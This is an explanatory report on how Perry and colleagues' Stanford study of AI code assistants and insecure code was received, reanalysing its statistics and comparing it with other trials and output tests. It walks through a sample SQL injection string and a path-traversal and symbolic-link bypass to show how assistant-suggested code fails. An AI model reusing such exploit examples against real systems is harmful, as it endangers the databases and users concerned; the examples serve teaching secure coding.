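# Reception of Neil Perry's study of AI assistants and insecure code

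## What the Stanford experiment did and found

An AI code assistant uses a language model to suggest or write code for a programmer. GitHub Copilot, an early and popular one, ran on Codex, a family of code-writing models that OpenAI released in 2021 and 2022. Codex was trained on public code, which includes class assignments, outdated examples and mistakes. A model trained on such code can reproduce its vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Security researchers identify types of flaw by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that MITRE maintains.

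By 2022 there was already evidence that a fair share of the code Copilot generated on its own contained weaknesses of this kind, but this didn't show what happens when a person writes code with an assistant. Sandoval (2026), who led a trial of this question at New York University, distinguishes in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* between a model's raw output and the code a person ships after working with the model. A programmer may repair a bad suggestion, discard it, or never ask for it. Programmers' beliefs also matter, because someone who wrongly thinks a piece of code is safe probably won't have it reviewed.

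Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava, Deepak Kumar and Dan Boneh of Stanford University report in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure. Perry posted the first version on 7 November 2022 and the final one, with some revised figures, on 18 December 2023.

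### The design

The team recruited 54 people, most of them students at two large American universities and the rest professionals from four companies, and gave each a $30 gift card. A screening question checked that they could read a simple loop. Some failed it and some quit, which left 47. The researchers assigned people at random, with two-to-one odds of getting the assistant, because they wanted plenty of data on how people used it. The assistant group had 33 people, and the other 14 worked without it.

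Of the 47 participants, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. Nearly nine in ten were between 18 and 24. The two randomly assigned groups had similar security training. According to the paper's list of participants, 10 of the 33 people in the AI group and 4 of the 14 controls had taken a security class. The groups differed more in programming experience, with a median of four years in the AI group and six among the controls (own calculation from the list).

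The team built its own desktop application rather than using Copilot. It had a code editor and a separate panel connected to codex-davinci-002, a more powerful Codex model than the one in the New York trial. Participants typed a prompt into the panel, read the output and copied whatever they wanted into the editor. They could also change the length of the response and its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. At the default of 0, the model picks the most likely one.

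Both groups had two hours and could search the web. The experiment therefore compared an assistant plus the web with the web alone, which is a fairer test than denying the control group all help. Participants also knew that the problems were related to security, so the results do not describe people who had no reason to think about security.

Participants received six tasks in random order. One asked for a JavaScript function that displays a user's input in the browser window. The researchers later found that they had worded this task too vaguely, since many people just opened a pop-up box or printed to the console, so they left it out and analyzed the other five.

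Two of the researchers read every solution, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity to define grades such as "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure". When they disagreed, three researchers met and decided by majority. Two researchers also watched all the screen recordings to see whether each mistake came from the assistant, the internet or the participant.

| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant (33 people) | Secure answers without it (14 people) |
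|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text with a secret key | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a given key | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name and an age to an SQL database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

Neither group did well. At most half of the control group wrote a secure answer to any given task, and only three of them did so for the signing task. This was partly because the standard for "secure" was strict. Code that encrypted text correctly but could not detect tampering counted as only partially secure, as did a signing function whose only fault was a poor source of random numbers.

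That fault explains most of the signing result. The assistant tended to use a software library whose documentation warns that it is insecure. In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues report that over 60% of the AI group used a library with unsafe randomness. Their explanation is that participants without the assistant went to the documentation, saw the warning and chose something else, while those with the assistant had less reason to look.

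Results on the C task were mixed. The assistant often produced JavaScript or Go when people wanted C, and many participants solved an easier version of the problem, which gave them fewer chances to make mistakes. One kind of mistake appeared only in the AI group. Some solutions handled negative numbers by multiplying the input by −1. An ordinary C integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. On typical machines, multiplying it by −1 overflows and gives the same negative number back.

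### Two failures, step by step

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose the function for the database task builds its command by joining pieces of text: a fixed beginning, then whatever name the user typed, then the age and a closing bracket. For a student called Ada, aged 20, the result is harmless:

`INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Ada', 20)`

Now suppose that someone types this as the name:

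`Ada', 20); DELETE FROM STUDENTS; --`

The function pastes it in as before. The database treats the quotation mark after "Ada" as the end of the name and the semicolon as the end of the command. The second command is to delete every student. The two dashes turn the leftover text into a comment, so it doesn't cause a syntax error. If the database connection accepts several commands at once, the table is now empty.

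This is SQL injection, number 89 in the CWE. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes it as user input that the database interprets as SQL rather than as data. The standard remedy is a prepared statement, in which the program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database treats a quotation mark in a name as part of the name. Codex sometimes produced prepared statements, but it joined strings more often. One participant in the Stanford study asked for a function that would add the inputs to a table named "Students", got a joined string back and copied it into the editor.

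The code for the directory task had a different flaw. The function had to open a file at a given path but refuse anything outside a folder called `/safedir`. The assistant's usual solution checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes that check, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads to a file outside the folder.

A symbolic link, which is a file system entry that points to another location, is harder to spot because the path looks normal. If `b` is a link inside `/safedir` that points to a private folder elsewhere, then `/safedir/b/a.txt` passes the check, but the operating system follows the link and opens a file in the private folder. A safe function resolves every pair of dots and every link to find the real location before comparing it with the permitted folder. Most people who got this right already knew the technique or found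 it on the web.

From the screen recordings, Perry and colleagues link the assistant to most of these errors. In the AI group, 73% made symbolic-link mistakes in which the assistant played a part, and 15% made them without its involvement. For SQL injection, the figures are 30% and 6%. The count is generous because it includes any mistake in which the assistant played some part, even if the participant and the web contributed too. Only the comparison with the control group bears on whether the same people would have done better alone.

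### What participants believed and how they worked

After the tasks, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that they had solved each one securely. The AI group's average was higher on every task. The gap matters most among people whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, those with the assistant averaged 3.5 and those without it averaged 2.0, so the AI group leaned towards thinking their answers were secure while the controls tended to suspect theirs were not. But the controls' average comes from very few people, because few of them wrote an insecure encryption answer. The difference in confidence was smaller among participants with secure answers.

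The AI group also rated how much they trusted the assistant to produce secure code. On all five tasks, people who gave secure answers trusted it less, on average, than people who gave insecure ones. The averages were 1.3 and 3.9 for the directory task. They were 1.0 and 3.4 for the signing task, but the 1.0 is the rating of the only person in the AI group who signed the message securely.

Distrust may have made the code safer, but participants gave their ratings after the work, and someone who knows about symbolic links has reason both to write the check properly and to doubt the assistant's version. The participants' remarks fit with knowledge playing a large part. One, who admitted to being very weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did."

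Participants' copying behaviour showed a similar pattern to their stated opinions. On the SQL task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs straight into their editor, and those with it copied 7%. For encryption the rates were 22% and 9%. On the signing and directory tasks, though, the two groups copied at about the same rate, and nobody copied any of the C output.

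Counting copied answers misses cases where a participant reworked the assistant's output, so the researchers also measured how much each final answer differed from the closest output the assistant had produced. They found that 86% of secure answers had needed significant edits. Insecure and partially secure answers ranged from near-copies to heavy rewrites, so editing did not guarantee security.

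Participants made 4.6 queries per task on average, and only 1% of all prompts mentioned security or safety. Participants were more likely to use the output when their prompt already contained code, such as the opening line of a function. Many participants fed the assistant's last output back in as the next prompt, sometimes for several rounds. This was much rarer among prompts that led to secure answers, perhaps because a poor choice of library in the first round carries over into every later round.

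The largest gaps were between participants who changed the AI assistant's temperature setting and those who didn't. About half the AI group never changed it. On encryption, 20% of those who changed the setting gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. On SQL, the figures were 20% and 47%. Perry and colleagues think a higher temperature may itself help, but they also suggest that people who are comfortable with programming tools may be more likely both to adjust the settings and to write safer code. Participants chose the temperature themselves, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

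### How much weight "significantly" can bear

According to the paper's abstract, the AI group wrote "significantly less secure code". Srivastava's workshop abstract of the same study, under the same title, omits "significantly". The word deserves some checking because in a statistical paper it usually means that the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, is below 0.05.

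Perry and colleagues' chi-squared tests support calling the difference in security between the two groups' code significant. These tests compare the observed counts for each task with those expected if both groups were alike, and they gave p-values below 0.05. The team's own regressions weigh against calling it significant. They estimate the assistant's effect while adjusting for security classes, student status and years of programming, which matters because the control group happened to be more experienced. The regressions also need a yes-or-no outcome, so "partially secure" answers were counted as secure for encryption and insecure for signing.

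With these controls in place, AI access has no statistically significant effect on any single task after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is needed because five independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The pooled effect across all tasks has p = 0.056. That differs little from 0.049, but most readers will take "significantly" to mean that the result fell below the 0.05 threshold.

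The chi-squared tests rely on an approximation that becomes poor when expected counts are small, and with 14 controls some are very small. Fisher's exact test avoids this problem by adding up the exact probabilities of every split at least as unlikely as the observed one. The Fisher values here are this report's own calculations. For insecure encryption answers (17 of 33 with the assistant, 2 of 14 without), the test gives a p-value of about 0.024. For secure signing answers (1 of 33 with, 3 of 14 without), it gives about 0.07, while an uncorrected chi-squared test gives 0.04. For secure answers to the directory task (4 of 33 with, 4 of 14 without), it gives about 0.21.

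The encryption result is the strongest, but even it depends heavily on very few people. If one more person in the control group had written an insecure encryption answer, making 3 of 14, the p-value would be about 0.1. The preprint's table does give the count as three.

The final paper reports the SQL result inconsistently. In the text, Perry and colleagues give the share of answers open to SQL injection as 36% in the AI group and 7% among the controls, with p = 0.041. In their table for the same task, the controls' insecure answers add up to 21%, or three people instead of one. The p-value of 0.041 matches one person. With three, the same test gives about 0.32 (own calculation), which is not significant. The regression is consistent with the table, since its SQL coefficient is −0.88 with a standard error of 0.82, about one standard error from zero. In the preprint both the text and the table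 had 7%, so the most likely explanation is that Perry and colleagues regraded some answers without updating the text. Anyone who cites the SQL task as a significant result is therefore probably relying on an outdated figure.

The effect still looks real, because four of the five tasks point the same way, the encryption gap is large, and the recordings show a plausible route from the assistant's suggestions to the flaws. But the sample is too small to say how big the effect is. Before their three-group trial of Google's Gemini assistant, Jost and colleagues calculated that they needed 53 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, whereas the Stanford control group had 14.

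### The limits the authors state

Perry and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more participants to detect subtler effects, such as that of a participant's background or native language. They found a hint of a language effect in the AI group, where non-native English speakers were less likely to solve the directory task correctly (p < 0.05). The control group showed no such pattern. If good results depend on rewording prompts easily, the assistant may work less well for some programmers than for others, but 33 people are too few to settle this.

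The researchers' main reservation is that university students may not represent the people who use code assistants regularly. Working developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code, and their employers may supply tools better suited to the company's own software. The position of the assistant's panel in the study's home-made interface, or the delay before it answered, could also have changed how people used the assistant. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much the assistant influenced any one answer, which is why they went through the recordings to trace the mistakes.

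## How the press and later authors reported the study

Most press coverage appeared in late December 2022 and January 2023, about seven weeks after Perry posted the first preprint. TechCrunch and The Register ran reports that other outlets retold. The Hindu (2022) took its story from TechCrunch, and TechRadar credited The Register.

Perry had posted a revised preprint on 16 December, and at least some reporters seem to have used it. Lewis Maddison's TechRadar article, *AI isn't really helping coders write better or more secure code*, quotes a p-value below 0.01 for the AI group's greater use of trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another. The first version of the preprint gives "p < 0.05" for the same result, and the final paper gives 0.018.

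### What Perry and Srivastava said

SC Media's *Code-generating AI-based apps contain more security flaws*, a short digest of the TechCrunch report, quotes both lead authors. Perry said that code-generating systems were "currently not a replacement for human developers". He thought that people using them outside their expertise should be concerned, and that those using them to speed up familiar work should carefully double-check the output and how it fits into the wider project.

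Double-checking only helps if the programmer knows what to check for. One participant in the study got a signing function from the assistant, wrote tests for it and submitted it once it passed. The tests checked whether the function worked, so they didn't catch that it was insecure.

Srivastava told TechCrunch that the tools could help with low-risk tasks such as exploratory research code. She also said that companies might do better with a model further trained on their own source code, since its output would be closer to their security practices. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and such a model could also learn any mistakes in the company's code.

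Much of the paper's advice is for people who build the tools. Perry and colleagues suggest displaying a library's documentation and warnings when the assistant recommends it, making the default settings of cryptography libraries safe, and scanning training code for known flaws before a model learns from it. The news reports mostly left out these proposals. Techzine reported the authors' optimism that assistants can help people write safer code if they check it and adjust the settings. But it also presented higher productivity as a finding, while Perry and colleagues say only that assistants may increase it.

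### What the reports got wrong or left out

Many reports led with GitHub Copilot, which the study didn't test. Computing's *AI assistants more likely to produce buggy, insecure code* opens with "AI coding tools like GitHub Copilot". Maddison also mentions Facebook's InCoder, which the paper mentions only as another example of a code model. *Generated Code Generates Overconfident Coders*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, has Copilot in its headline, but the article's text correctly describes Codex in a custom interface.

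The mix-up matters because people use the two tools differently. Copilot suggests code as the programmer types, while the study's participants had to ask for code and copy it over. In their lecture slides, Perry and colleagues note that assistants like Copilot can draw on other files in the project and that users see little of what goes into the prompt. Copilot users might accept suggestions with less thought, or they might get better ones because the model has access to more of their code. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

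The reports also made mistakes about the participants. The Hindu says all 47 used Codex, but only 33 did. ITPro's *Developers more likely to introduce security vulnerabilities in code when using AI* says that only university students took part, although 15% of participants were professionals. It also says that the control group relied only on their own knowledge, but they could search the web. Tech Monitor gets the web access right and gives the sizes of both groups, as DeepLearning.AI's article does, but it lists Verilog, a hardware design language, in place of JavaScript. The other reports named here omit the size of the control group, 14 people, which is probably the figure readers most need to judge the result.

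Computing, ITPro and Tech Monitor all gave the same two figures from the encryption task, 67% for the AI group and 79% for the controls. These are the shares of answers that worked, whether or not they were secure. ITPro wrongly calls them shares of "correct, secure code". The shares of secure answers were 21% for the AI group and 43% for the controls. This gap is wider and is the one relevant to the study's title, but none of the three reports gives these figures.

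Some reports made the study sound broader or harsher than it was. SC Media and The Hindu write about flaws in "apps", but participants wrote short functions, and four of the five tasks took them 11 to 14 minutes each. According to Tech Monitor, the researchers called users of assistants "delusional" about the quality of their code. The paper's phrase is "a false sense of security", which it applies to inexperienced users. Computing and Maddison, however, both include the caveat that the C task showed no clear harm.

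None of these reports includes a reply from GitHub or OpenAI. Computing quotes an earlier GitHub statement that Copilot helps people code 55% faster, and ITPro and Tech Monitor cite a GitHub survey in which 88% of developers felt more productive, but neither figure is about security.

GitHub didn't respond to the study directly in its later publicity either. Axios' *GitHub has a vision to make code more secure by design* (2023) describes Copilot as a tool that helps developers make their code more secure. It also cites GitHub's finding that users accepted about 30% of suggestions and that less experienced coders accepted slightly more. This is compatible with the Stanford data, in which people without security experience copied more of the assistant's output on two of the tasks. In a later post about its own controlled trial, GitHub treats developers' greater confidence as a benefit, because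 it lets them revise code "without the fear of causing errors". Perry and colleagues would probably worry about that confidence, since in their study the more confident group wrote less secure code.

### What changed after the coverage

The paper appeared in November 2023 in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, a major conference in the field. The study was described in the preprint's abstract as "the first large-scale user study" of its kind, but in the conference abstract as only "a user study". The old wording was hard to defend because the study had 47 participants, while the New York University trial, already cited in the preprint as concurrent work, had 58. In the final paper's conclusion, the study is still called a "first", but no longer "large-scale".

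The abstract also no longer says that participants who trusted the AI less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities, which Computing and ITPro had both reported. The finding remains in the body of the paper, where it is easier to see that it is a correlation. The introduction no longer includes the phrase "particularly significant results for string encryption and SQL injection", which Maddison had quoted.

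Some of the results also changed between the preprint and the final paper. In the preprint, 39% of the AI group and 64% of the controls gave a secure answer to the SQL task. In the final paper, the figures are 36% and 50%, so the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 14. On the C task, both groups were at 21% in the preprint, but the controls' figure fell to 14% in the final paper, which gave the AI group a small lead. The encryption and signing figures stayed the same.

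The final paper gives more detail about its methods. The preprint put its full significance tests in an appendix, while the final version names the chi-squared test in the main text, gives exact p-values and sets out the regressions, which make the evidence look weaker. It also says that the team assigned people to groups at random, while the preprint says only that the team assigned them. The final version reports how closely the two graders agreed, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For security, the values ran from 0.68 to 0.88, with the lowest on the signing task. This is good agreement, though a few grades could be disputed.

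Many readers may never have noticed these changes. On the web page where Perry posted all three versions, the old abstract still appears above the newest one. A month after the final version went up, security writer Bruce Schneier's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure* (2024) quoted the old abstract in full, including the phrase "first large-scale". The technology site OSNews quoted Perry and colleagues' newer abstract.

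### How later writers use it

The study is useful to companies that sell security training. One of them, Secure Code Warrior, calls it the "first large-scale user study" and cites it to argue that ChatGPT's code will have similar problems and that developers must be able to spot them. The study tested an older Codex model, so it can't show how secure ChatGPT's code is. It is better evidence that developers need to be able to spot flaws, because participants who knew about a flaw often avoided it.

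Policy writing can treat the study's question as part of a broader one. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the risks into models that generate insecure code, attacks on the models themselves, and later effects such as insecure code feeding back into training data. The brief has no separate category for what programmers do with a model's output, which has to fit under the first.

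Maddison writes that about 40% of programs "created with assistance from GitHub Copilot" contained vulnerable code. The article correctly credits this figure to earlier research, but that research tested Copilot's output on its own, not programs people wrote with its help. The Stanford study did not measure a general vulnerability rate for AI code, so it is a mistake to cite it for a figure of 40% or 45%.

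The next figure in the article is wrong. Maddison writes that the New York University trial found "10% more critical security bugs" among people with an assistant. Sandoval, who led that trial, describes the result as a rate "no more than 10% above the control group". The 10% is an upper limit, and the real difference could be much smaller or zero. Maddison presents a fairly reassuring result as a measured harm, which makes the two trials seem to agree.

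An online digest of AI papers has an entry for the New York trial under that paper's original title, *Security Implications of Large Language Model Code Assistants*. The entry reports significantly more vulnerabilities among Copilot users and more confidence in insecure code, which is close to what the Stanford study found. It also lists SQL injection among the flaws, although participants in New York wrote a shopping list in C that didn't use a database.

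### Objections and the authors' answers

The study has drawn little direct criticism, most of it about how widely the result applies. Peter van der Putten, who ran an AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, told Tech Monitor that the study was small but "very interesting", and that it fitted his company's broader research on how people rely on AI assistants.

In the final paper, Perry and colleagues respond to the point about size by calling their sample "substantial" given the work of collecting and analyzing the data. They add that their tests remain valid when one group is larger than the other, which is broadly right but doesn't make up for having so few controls. For larger studies, they suggest giving each person a single random task and recruiting through an online platform such as Prolific. They warn that these changes could bring in less qualified participants and make it harder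 to compare one person's work across tasks.

They had already conceded that students may not be representative of working developers, and their slides list "more software developers" as a goal for future work. In the final paper, they also acknowledge that the setting was artificial, with a time limit and no consequences for anyone's job. People might take more care with code they will have to maintain, though real deadlines could make them less careful.

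The age of the model is a stronger objection. Schneier cautioned that the result held for "today's programmers using today's AI assistants" and might not last even a few months. A reader replied that the paper dated from November 2022, so its "today" was already more than a year old. Tools have since changed in kind as well as quality. kampnotoj, in *AI Code Assistants*, still starts from the Stanford team's question but describes delegating work to an agent in ordinary language. The Stanford participants copied code one function at a time, which gave them more chances to look at it.

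Another of Schneier's readers summed up the study as "People who had to work harder got better results." This fits the authors' explanation that the control group read the documentation while the AI group relied on the assistant. If that explanation is right, part of the harm came from participants skipping the reading, and a better model would remove only some of it. In its article, DeepLearning.AI calls for an experiment that could help test this. It would compare people who use Codex, people who copy code from the web and people with no outside help, and count the time each group spends debugging.

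The main challenge to the finding has come from other studies, starting with the New York trial. Perry and colleagues call that trial "inconclusive" and point out that it used only C, the one language in which they too found mixed effects. In a 2026 account of the trial, Sandoval doesn't mention the Stanford study but concedes much of their point. He writes that programmers produce so many bugs in C, with or without an assistant, that the bugs could hide a difference between the groups, and that "the answer could flip" on web programming, where injection flaws are common.

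## Comparison with tests of AI output and other trials

Most studies cited alongside the Stanford one are output tests, in which researchers score code that a model writes from fixed prompts, with no programmer involved. They therefore don't measure the code that people end up with.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

The 40% figure for GitHub Copilot comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021). They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one. After discarding duplicates and code that wouldn't compile, they had 1,689 programs. About 40% of these contained the flaw the team was looking for.

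It is tempting to read this as the share of all AI code that is insecure, but the team designed every scenario so that a naive answer could contain a particular flaw. Results for single scenarios ran from 0 of 18 programs, for a function that redirects certain web requests, to 24 of 24, for code that uses a block of memory without checking that the system has granted it. The average depends on which scenarios go in. (The later version of *Asleep at the Keyboard?* in *Communications of the ACM* states that every scenario produced vulnerable code at least once, but its own table includes the 0 of 18.)

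The rate can be far lower on general programming problems with no security focus. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the New York trial, cites a test by Siddiq and colleagues in which a scanner found certain flaws in about 2% of Copilot's answers to such problems.

Other choices lowered the 40% figure. Pearce and colleagues checked each program for only one type of flaw and counted code as safe unless it was definitely vulnerable.

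They also found that the surrounding code strongly affected how secure Copilot's suggestions were. For one SQL task, 6 of its 25 answers were vulnerable to injection. When the researchers put a secure database function above the task, none of 18 answers were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when the function was insecure. A careful programmer may therefore get safer suggestions than a careless one, and a test with fixed prompts can't measure that difference.

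Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python scenarios with a newer Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25% according to their abstract, or from 35.35% to 25.06% according to their introduction. Some of this drop of nine or ten percentage points may come from differences in marking. In one scenario about storing passwords, the number of vulnerable suggestions fell from 18 of 20 to 0 of 10, but Pearce and colleagues had objected to weak hashing algorithms in such programs, while Majdinasab and colleagues chose to ignore the algorithm's strength. Some scenarios got worse, including one where a web program reads YAML data, in which the count rose from 5 of 19 to 17 of 22.

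Neither team gave its scenarios to people. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, came closer to a human comparison by starting from mistakes programmers had made. For each of 152 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, they gave Copilot the code up to the flawed lines and let it continue. Copilot reproduced the original flaw in about 33% of cases and the later fix in about 25%. In the rest it wrote different code, which may have had flaws of its own.

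They conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. But the comparison favours Copilot, because it includes only cases where a person had already introduced a flaw. A second programmer given the same 152 cases would probably have avoided many of the flaws too. Copilot's training data may also have included some of these projects, with or without the fix.

Code in real projects is a better guide to what people ship. Majdinasab and colleagues cite a study of Copilot-generated snippets in public GitHub projects, which found weaknesses of 42 types in over 35% of the snippets. Somebody had chosen to keep this code, so it isn't raw output. But we can't tell from this figure alone how often hand-written snippets in the same projects would have had weaknesses.

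Human-written code often contains vulnerabilities too. Asare and colleagues quote a report by the software company Synopsys, which found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 codebases. A codebase is much larger than a snippet, so the 81% is not comparable to the 35% for snippets.

### Current models

Newer models write working code much more often than Codex did, but the security of that code has improved slowly. Veracode, which sells software security products and so benefits from concern about insecure code, has published regular tests since July 2025. In July 2026, its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56% and the best new model at 68%. In October 2026, the average was 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73% (Veracode, 2026).

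The company presents 73% as a record, up from 68%. However, its *October GenAI Report* (2025) gave GPT-5 Mini 72%, so the best score has risen by only one point in a year.

The recent gain is also uneven, as Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Veracode had 18 models write code in four languages, without instructions about security, and checked for four kinds of flaw. Pass rates for cryptography (87%) and SQL injection (84%) barely moved between July and October. The rate rose from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers through a web page. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the remaining flaw, log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records.

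Pearce and colleagues' results for two of these flaws differ from Veracode's. In their main experiment, 19% of Copilot's programs in the cross-site scripting scenarios were vulnerable, compared with 58% in the SQL injection scenarios (own calculation). The models Veracode tested in 2026 failed 82% of the scripting tasks and 16% of the SQL tasks. The two teams used different tasks and languages and marked the answers differently, which is a more likely reason for the gap than models becoming four times worse at cross-site scripting.

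Another security company, Checkmarx, funded a study published in July 2026 but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. According to *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), the researcher Ilya Kabanov gave four leading models 200 tasks, some inside real open-source projects. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw in question. Kabanov's tasks, like Pearce's, target known weaknesses, so these figures aren't base rates either.

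Only 1% of prompts in the Stanford study mentioned security, but Kabanov's results suggest that adding security instructions may not be an easy remedy. On the tasks inside real projects, telling a model to follow security best practice raised the share of secure, working answers by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Having the model identify likely threats first and review its code afterwards raised the share to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computing. In several cases, the right defence appeared in a model's planning notes but not in its code.

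### The New York trial

Sandoval and colleagues asked students to write a shopping list program in C. The program stores the list as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions, including ones to add, remove and swap items. They could use the web but not help each other.

Half of the students had an assistant modelled on Copilot. Whenever a student paused for three quarters of a second, a short suggestion appeared in grey after the cursor, and the student could accept it or keep typing. The assistant ran on code-cushman-001, which the team picked for its speed. It was a weaker Codex model than the one used in the Stanford study.

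The researchers randomly assigned 105 volunteers, but only 58 finished writing code, 29 in each group. The groups looked similar in education and experience, though so many dropouts could still have made them differ in less visible ways. Three of the researchers read all the code together without knowing which group had written it. They counted a flaw as severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous types.

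An ordinary significance test could easily miss a real difference in a trial this small, so finding "no significant difference" would not have been reassuring. The New York team therefore used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects aren't much worse than the alternative's.

This test assumes that the assisted group's average flaw rate, μ₁, is more than 10% above the control group's rate, μ₀ (μ₁ > 1.1 × μ₀). If the data are unlikely enough under that assumption, the researchers reject it and conclude that any harm is below 10%. The margin is relative, so if the control group had 10 severe flaws per 100 lines, the assisted group could have up to 11. Sandoval and colleagues took the 10% from medical studies and acknowledge that any such threshold is a judgement. They published their data so that others could try a different one.

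The test for severe flaws per line gave p = 0.04 for functions that compiled and p = 0.06 for those that also passed the basic tests. The paper's text calls both results significant, although the second is just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The second result is arguably more important, because people are more likely to use code that works. The New York study's reassuring result is therefore about as fragile as the Stanford study's worrying one, whose pooled effect had p = 0.056.

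The result also depends on the measure. The assisted group had fewer flaws per line of code than the controls, with up to 22% fewer severe ones. But it had slightly more severe flaws per function that compiled, 2.21 against 2.09. The rows of the same table add up to 1.96 and 1.81 (own calculation), which still puts the assisted group slightly higher.

Both results can be true if the assisted group wrote longer functions, since extra lines lower the number of flaws per line. The two measures also differ because the per-line figure is an average over students, while the per-function figure gives more weight to students who finished more functions. Flaws per function seems the more natural measure for anyone who has to run the program, because harmless extra lines don't make a function safer. But the p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 apply only to flaws per line.

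The team also traced 564 flaws in the assisted group's code to their origin. Students had written 63% of them, and 36% came from Codex suggestions, some of which the students had edited. Students had also written 60% of the lines, so their own code and the assistant's were about equally prone to flaws.

The researchers also had Codex write the whole program without a student and checked five of the results by hand. These had 2.02 severe flaws per compiling function, close to the rates in both groups of students. Students in the control group, who had no AI, did no better, so the rate is less alarming than it would have looked in a test of AI output alone.

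Codex did seem to spread one flaw, "use after free", which can occur when a program stores the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, and that memory is later released. The flaw was more common in the assisted group, and for 17 of the 24 students whose code had it, it first appeared in a suggestion. Even when a student introduced it, Codex often then suggested it again.

The trial can't help with the question of overconfidence, because the exit questionnaire covered only the students' backgrounds.

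### A smaller trial with Copilot

Two years later, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan's *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2024) reported a trial meant partly as a loose replication of the Stanford and New York work. The 25 participants, mostly graduate students, each solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without, with an hour for each. The easier problem was to sign a user in to an application, and the harder was to process a file of transactions. The researchers told everyone to write secure code.

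They scored each solution by the percentage of possible flaws it avoided. They did this by hand because CodeQL, the scanner that Pearce and colleagues had used for most of their scenarios, missed every flaw in a set of test samples.

Solutions averaged 77 with Copilot and 81 without it on the sign-in problem, and 57 and 50 on the transaction problem. Neither difference is close to significant (p = 0.44 and 0.36), though the abstract treats the higher score with Copilot on the transaction problem as a sign that it helps with harder work.

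Asare and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that their code was secure. On the transaction problem, people without Copilot were generally less confident, and their scores were somewhat lower. The Copilot users' greater confidence was therefore not obviously misplaced, unlike that of the AI group in the Stanford study.

### Why the results differ

| | Stanford study | New York trial | Copilot trial |
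|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students | 58, mostly students | 25, mostly graduate students |
| Languages | Python, JavaScript, C | C | C |
| Tasks analyzed | Five short security tasks | One program with 11 functions | Two longer problems |
| Time allowed | Two hours in total | Two weeks | One hour per problem |
| Assistant | Codex in a separate panel | Weaker Codex, suggestions in the editor | Copilot, suggestions in the editor |
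| Main security measure | Share of people with secure answers | Severe flaws per line | Percentage of possible flaws avoided |

The simplest explanation is the programming language. Neither trial that used only C found clear harm, and Perry and colleagues' C task was also inconclusive. That result is weak support, however, because Codex wrote C so unreliably that participants copied none of its output.

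Language is also hard to separate from the kind of task. Most of the Stanford tasks depended on one or two decisions, such as which library to use for signing or whether to use a prepared statement, so an answer could fail if the participant accepted one bad choice from the assistant. The shopping list gave students many chances to forget a check, and the control group forgot many of them. With about two severe flaws per function in both groups, grading each function only as secure or insecure would probably have failed many in both groups and hidden any modest difference between them.

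The interface may have added to this. Stanford participants often asked for a whole function, which left the important decisions to the assistant. In New York, Codex suggested short pieces of code that continued a file the student was already writing. Pearce and colleagues' SQL experiment suggests that a model tends to match the security of the code around it, which would bring the assisted group's flaw rate closer to the students' own. This is plausible, but none of the three teams compared the two interfaces on the same task.

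Model strength alone doesn't explain much, since the Stanford team used the more powerful Codex and found more harm. Perhaps people check a better model less. A model can also write more working code without writing safer code. In one of Kabanov's tests, the model with the highest rate of correct code ranked last for security.

Time is probably not the main reason either. Students in New York had far longer to revise their work, but Sandoval and colleagues found little sign that those with the assistant used the time it saved them to fix flaws. The 25 participants in the Copilot trial had only an hour per problem, and the trial showed no clear harm, though one that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

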